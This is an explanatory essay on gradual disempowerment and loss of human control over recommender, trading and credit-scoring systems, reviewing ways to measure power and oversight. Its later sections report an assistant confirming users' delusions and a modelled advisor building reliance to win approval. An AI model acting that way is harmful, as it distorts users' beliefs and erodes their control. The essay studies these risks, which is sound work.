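# Have recommender systems, trading algorithms and credit scores already taken decisions out of human hands?

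## What would it mean for people to lose the steering of an automated system?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make choices people used to make case by case. Three kinds have been widely used for long enough that researchers can study their effects: the rankers that order social media feeds, the programs that trade in financial markets, and the scores that help decide who gets credit. All three are optimizing systems, which repeatedly pick the option that scores highest on a goal someone has set, such as clicks, profit or repaid loans. Some AI researchers predict that people will gradually lose influence over society by handing one decision after another to machines. Feeds, trading programs and credit scores are an obvious place to look for early signs of this, since people handed over those decisions years ago. Whether they show such signs depends on what counts as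 losing control, which can mean several quite different things.

### The three systems

A feed ranker decides which posts a person sees, and in what order. On early social media, users mostly made that choice themselves by picking whom to follow. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traced the change from subscriptions to networks in which posts spread because friends reshared them, and then to feeds that an algorithm fills using its own predictions. Ranking matters even where users still choose whom to follow, because few of them read to the bottom. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The usual goal of ranking is engagement, a score that counts moment-to-moment actions such as likes, comments and minutes watched. In a separate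 guide to feed design, researchers writing for the same institute explain this goal by the business model, since these measures represent attention, which the companies sell to advertisers.

A trading program decides what to buy or sell, at what price and when. In the United States, people once made these decisions face to face on an exchange floor or by telephone with a dealer. Automated matching of orders has mostly replaced both, according to the legal scholars Mahoney and Rauterberg in *The Regulation of Trading Markets*. Firms that use algorithms now do work similar to that of the floor specialists, who steadied the market by buying when prices fell and selling when they recovered. These firms typically earn a small fraction of a penny per share and depend on high volume, the finance scholar James Angel told the US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Their programs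 have correspondingly narrow goals. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* describes strategies that profit from the gap between buying and selling prices, and others that profit when the same stock trades at different prices in different places.

A credit score is a number that ranks applicants by their predicted chance of repaying. It affects whether a person gets a loan and on what terms, which a loan officer used to decide after reading the application and often meeting the applicant. The statistical model behind the score is designed to predict accurately, so that people with high scores repay more often than people with low ones. The lender then picks a cut-off score, aiming to make a profit. In some cases the score alone determines the outcome, and in others an employee sees the score and still makes the decision.

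### The prediction of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the prediction in detail. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden break, in which one system, or several acting together, outmaneuver the people and institutions around them. Gradual disempowerment needs no such moment and no plot. It is the slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation. The argument has six steps:

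1. People live with large systems, such as economies and governments, that respond to human action and broadly deliver what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems in line with human wishes. People act on them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these holds weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
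4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people did and so widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another. A firm can turn economic power into influence over the law, and influence over the law into more economic power.
6. If enough of the systems drift, and drift together, people end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes to any real degree. In the extreme they could no longer secure their own survival.

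Much of the argument depends on the difference between explicit and implicit control. People exercise explicit control on purpose, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from being needed. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever it thinks of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it would have little incentive to give citizens a voice. They add that implicit control is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even regimes that murdered their own subjects needed people to run them, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

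Competition pushes firms to replace people, because a manager who keeps them in jobs that machines do better and more cheaply loses ground to a rival who doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure in government, the arts and even companionship. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because every firm could get the system it wanted and their combined choices could still push people out.

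The argument has critics, but it is specific enough to check against cases. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, feeds are part of culture, trading and lending are part of the economy, and the state regulates all three. The cases mainly provide evidence on two of the claims, that control weakens as human participation falls and that machines act on existing bad incentives more strongly than people did. They offer little evidence about whether drift in many systems adds up to disempowerment, which is the last step of the argument.

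Kulveit and colleagues write that only a "small amount of choices" has so far passed to algorithms for recommendation, trading and logistics, so their case does not rest on these systems. Their prediction concerns a much larger handover. If they are right, calm in these fields would not refute it, and even severe trouble would not yet be what they predict. But a small share of a society's choices can be most of the choices in one field, as the near-disappearance of floor trading shows, and the mechanism should be visible in such a field if it works as they describe. The overall share has presumably grown since they published this in January 2025. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which opens by remarking that big technology companies seem to release new AI assistants almost daily.

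### What it takes to be in control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most writers on AI who use the phrase "loss of control" never say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that someone wants. Even a lottery winner does not control the draw, because luck is not reliable. They add that the outcome must not be a foregone conclusion, so someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise.

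On this definition, control is about people getting what they set out to get, even if they don't direct every part of the process. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. Steering is people's narrower ability to set a particular system's goal, see what the system does, and change or stop it in time. A company might steer its feed ranker perfectly and still miss its revenue target because advertisers have left.

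Chin and colleagues also write the definition as a function. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when system *s* gives a good chance of reaching goal *g*, and "no" otherwise. A person or group is in control of goal *g* if some system *s* is available to them for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". Someone can be in control of one goal without being in control of another. A delivery company, for example, can control its delivery times but not its fuel costs. It can also fail at a lower-level goal by losing one truckload of goods, while still getting the customers' parcels to them by other means. Chin and colleagues therefore insist that any statement about control specify who is in control and at what level.

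The definition is broad enough that a great many mishaps would qualify. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, and they conclude that the potential for losing some control to AI has existed for a long time. A finding that somebody has lost control is of little use without an account of how much they lost and whether they could get it back.

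According to Chin and colleagues, being in control requires setting and resetting goals, a working control loop, requisite variety, and goal alignment. These give four tests of people's control over an automated system: whether they can reset its goal, observe and correct it, act with enough speed and force, and keep the goals of its parts in line with their own. The thermostat, which Chin and colleagues use as an example throughout, illustrates all four tests well.

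**Resetting the goal.** Someone who sets a thermostat to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C can turn the dial whenever the tenants complain. Resetting is harder when the goal is built into expensive equipment, or equipment that runs somewhere out of reach. Such a system can go on working reliably toward a goal nobody wants any more. Chin and colleagues warn that an organization may keep an outdated goal because replacing the system that pursues it would be too expensive.

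A control loop senses, decides and intervenes. In a heating system, the thermometer reads 17°C, the thermostat compares this with the target, the boiler fires, and the thermometer takes another reading. If the thermometer is next to a sunny window, it can read too high and leave the rooms cold, however good the boiler is. The occupants form a second loop when they feel cold, work out why and adjust the dial. Whether people still steer the system depends on this second loop. Chin and colleagues name credit approval and content moderation among the fields where machine-learning models now make choices in real time. The staff responsible for such a model need a similar loop around it, so they must be able to see whom it turns away and correct its mistakes.

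**Speed and force.** W. Ross Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It holds that a system must have enough capacity to counteract the disturbances it faces. In a blizzard, a thermostat may read the temperature correctly and turn on the boiler, but the room will still go cold if the boiler is too weak. A thermostat that took one reading a year would fail even in mild weather. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A powerful boiler may fail in the same blizzard if its owner has capped its output to save fuel. Both limits apply to human supervisors, since an off switch is of little use to someone who needs five minutes to reach it when the damage takes five seconds, or to someone who has standing instructions not to use it.

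**Keeping the parts in line.** A simple thermostat passes this test because it has one goal and no parts with goals of their own. If an air conditioner on a separate controller is set to cool the room above 19°C while the heating is set to 21°C, the two machines will work against each other even though neither is faulty. In organizations, the conflict often comes from a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery company that pays a bonus for completed deliveries and counts a delivery as complete when the driver scans the barcode at the address. A dishonest driver could earn the bonus by scanning every code and keeping the parcels. Engagement is also a proxy, as Narayanan points out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company cannot tell how showing a single post affects its long-term aims, such as keeping users happy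 and coming back, so it has the ranker predict clicks and viewing time.

One event can fail more than one of these tests. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, a rubber seal had failed in the cold, which is a lack of capacity. NASA was also under pressure to launch often, which conflicted with launching safely. Chin and colleagues use the disaster to show that the diagnosis depends on the question. Asking which part failed leads to a better seal, while asking why NASA launched on such a cold morning leads to a different schedule. The diagnosis also depends on the question when a feed or a trading program produces a bad outcome, because the software may have done precisely what its owner's incentives favored.

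### Delegation, transfer of power and loss of steering

The phrase "taken out of human hands" can mean three things when applied to a decision. Chin and colleagues' example of a delivery company helps to distinguish them.

The company tells its drivers which parcels to deliver and by when, and lets them decide how to drive the truck and unload the boxes. This is delegation, which means handing over decisions while keeping the ability to take them back. If a driver does the job badly, the company can send someone else. Delegation usually adds to control, since no dispatcher could drive fifty trucks from an office. Chin and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's idea of a "control paradox", in which people sometimes have to give up control over details to reach the larger goal.

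Now suppose the company brings in software that plans every route and ties pay to the number of items delivered. Drivers used to choose the order of their stops and their own pace, and now the managers who configure the software choose for them. This is a transfer of power, in which decisions move from one group of people to another through a system. The managers have lost no control, but the drivers can fairly complain that they have lost control of their working day, and they may form a union to win some of it back.

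People have lost the steering of an automated system when no person or institution can in practice redirect it, whoever formally owns it. A truck sliding on ice is an everyday example. The driver is holding the wheel, the company owns the truck, and both want it to stop, but for the moment neither can stop it. No one else has gained the control that the driver lost. Chin and colleagues make the same point about AI, stressing that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any machine taking it.

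People can lose the steering of an automated system briefly or permanently, and how long the loss lasts matters as much as whether it happens. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until one book was priced at more than $23 million. Neither seller can have wanted a price that nobody would pay. Either could presumably have corrected it on noticing, so the loss lasted only until someone looked. Kulveit and colleagues predict a far more serious loss, which people would notice but be unable to reverse.

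People who delegate decisions to an automated system can lose control of them if they don't maintain the ability to take them back. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it let its workforce shrink. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company later admitted that it had gone too far and began to hire people again. Klarna could reverse course, at some expense, because people with the right skills were still available to hire. A lender that had not trained a loan officer in thirty years might find this much harder, even if it had every legal right to switch off its scoring model.

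A company can still be in control of a feed that serves its users badly. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking algorithm selected for them. That is a failure of alignment for the users, but it doesn't show that the company has lost control. YouTube, for instance, ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, then switched to expected watch time because misleading thumbnails had spread across the site. People inside the company saw a result they disliked and changed the goal, which is what steering consists of.

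According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's guide to feed design, it suits technology companies to portray their algorithms as great beasts they can barely control, because they can then take credit for the good results and disown the harmful ones. The guide calls this portrayal "fundamentally inaccurate", and its account of how feeds work supports that judgment as far as goals and design are concerned. But Narayanan argues that much of what happens on a platform emerges from the interaction between ranking and human behavior, and that researchers are not close to explaining all the feedback loops. A company can therefore firmly control its ranker's goal but have only loose control over the ranker's effects on public life.

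The distinction also determines which remedies can work. If power has moved to a company, a legislature can give it orders, users can leave, and researchers can try to measure its hold over users, for which they have proposed a quantity called performative power. If steering has been lost, ordering the owner to act achieves nothing, but a mechanism installed beforehand to halt the system can help. Talk of untamable beasts can suggest that people have less control than they do, while formal ownership can suggest that they have more. A trading firm may own its program and employ the people who wrote it, yet still be unable to stop it before the money is gone.

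A transfer of power is therefore weak evidence on its own for the prediction of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues discuss both power concentrating in a few people and power passing to AI, and only the second takes influence away from humanity as a whole. The first could lead to the second if those few people, under the same competitive pressure, handed their own decisions to AI and then could not take them back.

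## How can a shift of decision power be measured?

Researchers have tried to measure how far a company can change people's behavior, how often a human reviewer changes a machine's decision, and how much a person can still bring about alone. The first is evidence about a transfer of power and the second about steering. Researchers devised most of these measures for other purposes, such as antitrust cases or robot design, so each covers only part of the prediction of gradual disempowerment.

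### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted a measure of a digital platform's power that competition authorities could use. Authorities usually begin by defining a market, which is difficult when one company serves viewers, video makers and advertisers at the same time. Performative power does without the market. It is the largest average change in people's behavior that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

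*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

- *U* is the population, such as all the viewers of a video site, and |*U*| is the number of people in it. The sum Σ runs over every person *u* in *U*.
- *F* is the set of actions open to the firm, and *f* is one of them, such as a new ranking model.
- *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, for example the minutes a day they spend watching a certain genre.
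- *z_f*(*u*) is what the same person would do if the firm took action *f*.
- dist is the distance between the two. For minutes of viewing it is the difference with its sign dropped, so that ten minutes less counts the same as ten minutes more.
- E is the expected value, which averages over chance.
- sup, short for supremum, is in effect the largest value that any action in *F* could produce.

Suppose a video site tests two ranking changes. One moves average viewing of a genre by 2 minutes a day, and the other moves it by 6. The site's performative power over that genre is then at least 6 minutes a day. It could be higher, because some of the many changes the site didn't test might move viewing further. An experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on the firm's power.

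Comparing group averages can also understate an action's effect. If a change leads half the viewers to watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less, average viewing does not change, even though the site has changed everyone's viewing by ten minutes. So although a large measured effect is good evidence that the firm has power, a small one is weak evidence that it has little.

The result depends on what the investigator puts into the formula. *U* could be the people who make videos instead of those who watch them, and *z* could be the length or type of video they produce to suit the ranking. A site might have great power over video makers and much less over viewers. Hardt and colleagues leave open how best to make these choices in a given market.

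They do show that a firm's power is limited in a simplified model, where people adapt to its algorithm to get a favorable decision only as long as the benefit outweighs the effort. Suppose the service is worth 10 to a user and an alternative that takes no effort is worth 7. The user will put in at most 3 units of effort, and none if the alternative is just as good. Personalization, by contrast, increases the firm's power, because a firm that can set a separate rule for each person can push each of them to their own limit.

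Competition can remove the power entirely. In another version of the model, two firms offer the same service and people choose the one with the lower bar for acceptance. The firms undercut each other until any lower bar would lose them money. A firm that then raised its bar would lose its applicants to its rival, so neither can change anyone's behavior. Real users can seldom switch so freely. For example, someone whose friends all use one social network can't get the same thing from another.

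Hardt and colleagues also warn that firms with little power individually can have a great deal together, for example if they collude because they share owners. This seriously limits the measure's use as a test for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the combined effect of many firms' choices, and an investigator who measured one firm at a time could miss that effect because each firm seemed to have almost no power.

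A firm can improve its predictions by learning what people are like or by making them easier to predict, perhaps by rewarding video makers for consistency. Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra accuracy from making people easier to predict is at most proportional to the firm's performative power. A firm with very little performative power therefore has little reason to try to change people instead of just learning about them.

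They distinguish power from harm and treat a high value as a reason to investigate further. A high value also doesn't show that the company's managers are in control. A ranker that nobody could redirect might change viewing time by as many minutes as one whose managers adjust it every morning.

### The search engine experiment

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested the concept of performative power on this case, using a method that did not require Google's cooperation.

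The researchers recruited 85 people to install a Chrome extension. Whenever they searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random, and showed the page that way. Sometimes it changed nothing. On Google, it could also swap the first result with the second or third, swap the second with the third, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes. Anyone who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. The researchers recorded which position people clicked but not what they searched for, and they discarded each person's first four days of data in case the novelty of taking part had affected their behavior. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they collected 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning.

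People clicked the top result 43% of the time when Google's order was left unchanged. When the extension moved that result down one place, the figure fell to 24%, a loss of about 44% of its clicks. When it was moved down two places, it lost more than half. On the 3.2% of searches where shopping boxes appeared, the combination of ads, boxes and a drop of one place reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

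In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks on average. The result Google had ranked first drew more clicks at the top than other results did when the extension put them there, which suggests that relevance also mattered. Still, the ranking accounts for a good part of what looks like the user's own choice.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then work out what this could mean for a price-comparison site. They suppose that 80% of its visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second. They take a loss of 66% at the first position, assume a somewhat smaller one at the second, and estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

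The volunteers were a convenience sample whom the researchers had approached personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. But the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK, which makes the Google result more credible. The effect on Bing looked even larger, but it rests on only about 600 searches. Older evidence comes from advertising. Hardt and colleagues used an estimate by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam that moving a search ad from the second slot to the first brings 0.0048 more clicks per showing, which is 21% of the average click rate in the second slot.

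All these figures measure people's immediate behaviour. The extension made only mild changes, partly because users may react when results get noticeably worse. The Commission had to abandon an experiment on Bing after a week for this reason. A search engine that drastically and permanently rearranged its results might lose some users and, with them, some of its power. The same caution applies to experiments on social media feeds, such as one on X, because they also run for a limited time.

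### The override rate

Performative power concerns the people a system affects. Inside an organization, an employee often checks the machine's decisions, and the obvious measure is the override rate, the share of those decisions that the employee changes.

Suppose a lender's program decides 1,000 loan files and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer changes 30 decisions, of which 20 were errors and 10 were correct. The override rate is 3%, but the reviewer has caught only 20% of the errors. Eighty errors remain and the reviewer has added 10, so 90 files end up wrong instead of 100.

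Other reviewers could have the same override rate with very different results:

| Reviewer | Decisions changed | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Files wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 30 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| One who changes only errors | 30 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| One who picks files at random (on average) | 30 | 3 | 27 | 124 |

The remedy is to count the outcomes separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, distinguishes errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer changes, and unclear cases that go to someone else for a decision.

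A low override rate might also mean that the machine makes few mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to write and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine that is known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate doesn't guarantee good oversight either, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

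Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell a wrong decision from a right one, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they reject a decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that check recommendations, and notes that a single accuracy score can't show which of the two has changed.

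The reviewer in the example rejects 20% of the wrong decisions and only about 1% of the right ones, which suggests that they can tell the two apart fairly well but are very reluctant to step in. Suppose the lender tells this reviewer to be more suspicious, and they become neutral between accepting and rejecting but no better at spotting errors. On the standard model, which assumes that the evidence in right and wrong files follows two bell curves of equal width, the reviewer would now catch about three-quarters of the errors but also overturn more than 200 of the 900 correct decisions. The override rate would rise from 3% to about 29%, and the number of wrong final decisions would rise from 90 to about 235. A lender that set its staff a target for overrides could easily make its decisions worse.

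The example assumes that somebody knows which 100 files are wrong, but in real work nobody does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests planting known faults among the cases and counting how many the reviewer finds. Studies of human reviewers also need cases whose right answers the researchers already know.

A reviewer who finds every error may still be unable to act on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring and intervention as separate requirements, and includes in intervention the opportunity and resources to stop a system or change its output. The override rate also covers only individual decisions. A bank employee could correct every unfair refusal they review and still have no say over the cut-off score, the model's goal or which files the bank sends for review.

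### Empowerment and the control-loss index

A different approach starts from the person and measures how much they can still affect what happens. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 under the name "empowerment", which has a technical meaning here. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors pick up later. Channel capacity comes from communications engineering, where it is the most information that a line can carry. Here the world takes the place of the line, and a person "sends" information by acting on it:

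Empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S′*)

*A* is the action and *S′* is the state that follows. *I*, their mutual information, is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all possible ways *p*(*a*) of choosing among the actions.

When each action always has the same result, the formula reduces to counting the distinct outcomes. Suppose a social media user has four buttons, and each produces a different feed. The user's empowerment over the feed is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the buttons produce the same feed, only three outcomes are left and the figure drops to about 1.6 bits. If all four produce the same feed, it is zero. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that this is true of any agent whose actions all lead to the same next state. The figure is also lower when buttons work only some of the time.

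Empowerment measures what people could do, whether or not they do it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximum in the formula as a way to score a situation, not a model of how the person will behave. Delegation by itself therefore does not lower the score, and a user who never touches the four buttons scores the same as one who presses them all day.

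The formula's weakness is that it ignores what people want. Four feeds that the user hates count for the same 2 bits as four that the user likes. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this objection in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and propose a measure based on goals. For each goal a person might have, they take a discounted probability that the person would attain it and raise it to a power (they suggest squaring it). They then add up the results and take the logarithm. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power. Because of the squaring, two certain goals count for more than four that each depend on a coin toss.

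Heitzig and Potham also combine different people's scores in a way that penalizes inequality. With the inequality parameter set to 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2, while a pair with 5 bits and 1 bit scores only about 0.9, although both pairs have six bits in total. So their measure, unlike the others, depends on how power is divided among people. Using it requires a model of how people behave for every goal they might have, which would be hard to build for a real feed or bank. They designed the measure for AI systems to maximize.

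Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, is concerned with how control is lost over time. The paper considers an AI that can only give advice, which people are always free to ignore. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. In the model, a number ε stands for the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice, and it changes with use:

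next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades and η is how strongly a message builds it. If η is 0.1 for every message and reliance doesn't fade, it rises from zero to 10% after the first message, 19% after the second and about 27% after the third.

Oberman's control-loss index compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can expect now. It has three parts:

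- **Displacement** is the damage already done to the person's situation, which would remain even if they stopped listening today.
- **Channel loss** is the drop in what the person can guarantee from here on, assuming that the advisor gives the worst advice it could.
- **The benevolence credit** is how much better the advisor's actual advice is than the worst case. It counts against the other two.

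Suppose a person chooses every day between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth nothing, and would always choose the hard task without advice. If reliance has reached 40%, a bad advisor could divert the person to the easy task 40% of the time. The person can then guarantee at most 0.6 a day, so the channel loss is 0.4. If the advisor always recommends the hard task, the person gets the full 1, the benevolence credit is 0.4, and the index is zero. But the guarantee is still 0.6, and as Oberman points out, the person could not resist if the good advice stopped. An index of zero can therefore hide a large loss of control, so the channel loss is the more important figure to monitor.

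Suppose the advisor's reward in the model is the user's approval, and people approve more of an advisor they already rely on. A message that builds reliance gets slightly less approval now and more later, so it increases total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough. With one set of numbers, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. Someone who checked each message separately, or checked the system only once at launch, would miss this difference. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on reliance limits the channel loss and that resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but neither measure undoes the displacement.

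This is a theoretical model with no data from real users, and it reduces reliance to a single number, which Oberman calls a caricature. It leaves out any change in what the person wants. It also always compares the person with their initial unaided ability, although that ability fades with disuse.

### Disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in actual use of AI. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For instance, someone who cares about a forest might ask an AI to write a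 public comment on plans to clear it, then submit a text that doesn't express their view.

Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment, such as those in which Claude confirmed a delusion or the user handed over one personal decision after another. They took 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model screened out the irrelevant ones, and a larger one rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

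Among the severe cases, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Severe cases involving value judgments and actions were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

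The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

The potential rates are less precise than they look. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still often have confused moderate with severe. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as high-precision estimates and expect other companies' assistants to have different rates.

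In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to others. Approval was also above average when there were signs that a user had come to believe something false, but well below average when users had acted against their values. People evidently notice some losses of control and miss others, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of these losses.

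Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their example is navigating by GPS instead of by the stars. The control-loss index would count a loss for Oberman's driver, who can no longer find the way alone, but this definition may not. The study also assesses each conversation separately and concerns individuals. Gradual disempowerment could happen even to people whose beliefs are accurate and whose choices are their own.

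### Whether people can take the decisions back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers scoring human influence over civilization on a scale from 0 to 1. It notes that such a score does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. A low score also describes only one moment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it.

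The measures in use reveal little about that last condition. Google's measured power to redirect clicks would be the same whether or not a court could order it to change its ranking next month. An override rate of 3% could come from a bank that could return to human decisions within a week or from one that has nobody left to make them. Oberman's displacement term comes closer, since it covers damage that remains after the advice stops, but it is a quantity in a model.

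The most direct test of whether people can take decisions back is to have them try. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly do the work without the machine, and that their employer record how many planted faults they catch unaided. A bank could extend this by having staff decide a sample of loan applications without the score, then recording how long they took and how many of the loans defaulted. A good result would show that the bank had kept the necessary skills, but not that it could afford to rely on them while its rivals kept their scoring models.

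## How does a feed ranking system choose, and who sets its goal?

A feed ranker works in six steps. It gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will react to each, combines the predictions into one score per post, filters the results, displays them, and learns from what the user does next. Learned models do most of this, but company staff decide how much each kind of reaction counts. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so its ranker is unusually well documented.

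### From thousands of posts to one feed

Scoring every post on a large platform each time someone opened the app would take too much computing, so the ranker starts with a smaller pool of candidates. Part of X's pool comes from accounts the user follows. The rest comes from a model that searches for posts by accounts the user doesn't follow, as X (2026) explains in the notes that accompany its code. One neural network turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, a second turns each post into another list, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

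A single list of numbers can describe a person badly. It may place someone who likes chess and gardening at a point between the two, where few posts interest them. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), written by engineers at TikTok and unrelated to the platform X, describes a model that generates several points for each user, so that one can land among the chess videos and another among the gardening videos. TikTok uses it for one category of content. The engineers report that two successive launches raised engagement by about 4.1% in that category and by about 0.01% overall.

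A second model then predicts what the user would do with each candidate, including liking it, replying, reposting it, blocking its author or reporting it. X's model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the kind of neural network that also powers chatbots, and it bases its predictions on the user's past reactions. A post's score doesn't depend on which other candidates are in the pool.

The ranker combines the predictions into a score, sorts the posts and filters them. X removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts before scoring, and checks for spam and violence afterwards. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through the August 2026 code with the help of AI, reports that 50 posts are kept after scoring and 35 are shown. The extra 15 allow for posts that fail the later checks. These checks are stricter for posts by strangers, so a post can be shown only to its author's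 followers.

Finally, the user's reactions become training data for later versions of the model. People can react only to posts they have seen, and the search engine experiment showed how strongly position affects what they click. The training data for the next model therefore depends partly on how the previous one ranked posts.

### How the weights decide

To combine the predictions, the ranker multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

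score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction)

Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If likes and comments count equally, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.07. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, B ranks higher, with 0.19 to A's 0.15. The two posts tie when a comment counts three times as much. The predictions are the same in every case, so the weight given to comments determines which post ranks higher.

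Staff therefore steer the ranking by setting the weights. A model can learn from data how likely a comment is, but not how much the company should value one.

X's code gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026) explains that the report weight multiplies the chance that the viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. That chance is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. Some people's claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong.

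With X's weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.17. If B has a 1 in 25,000 chance of being reported, it loses about 0.01 and still ranks above A. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, B loses 0.234, its score falls below zero, and it drops to the bottom of the feed.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing the goal of the teams behind the company's News Feed from helping users find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions", especially with friends and family. He said people would probably spend less time on Facebook as a result, but the time would be better spent.

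The company also had a commercial reason for the change. Users had been commenting, liking and resharing less during 2017, and people inside the company worried that they might eventually leave. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported this in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, using internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied.

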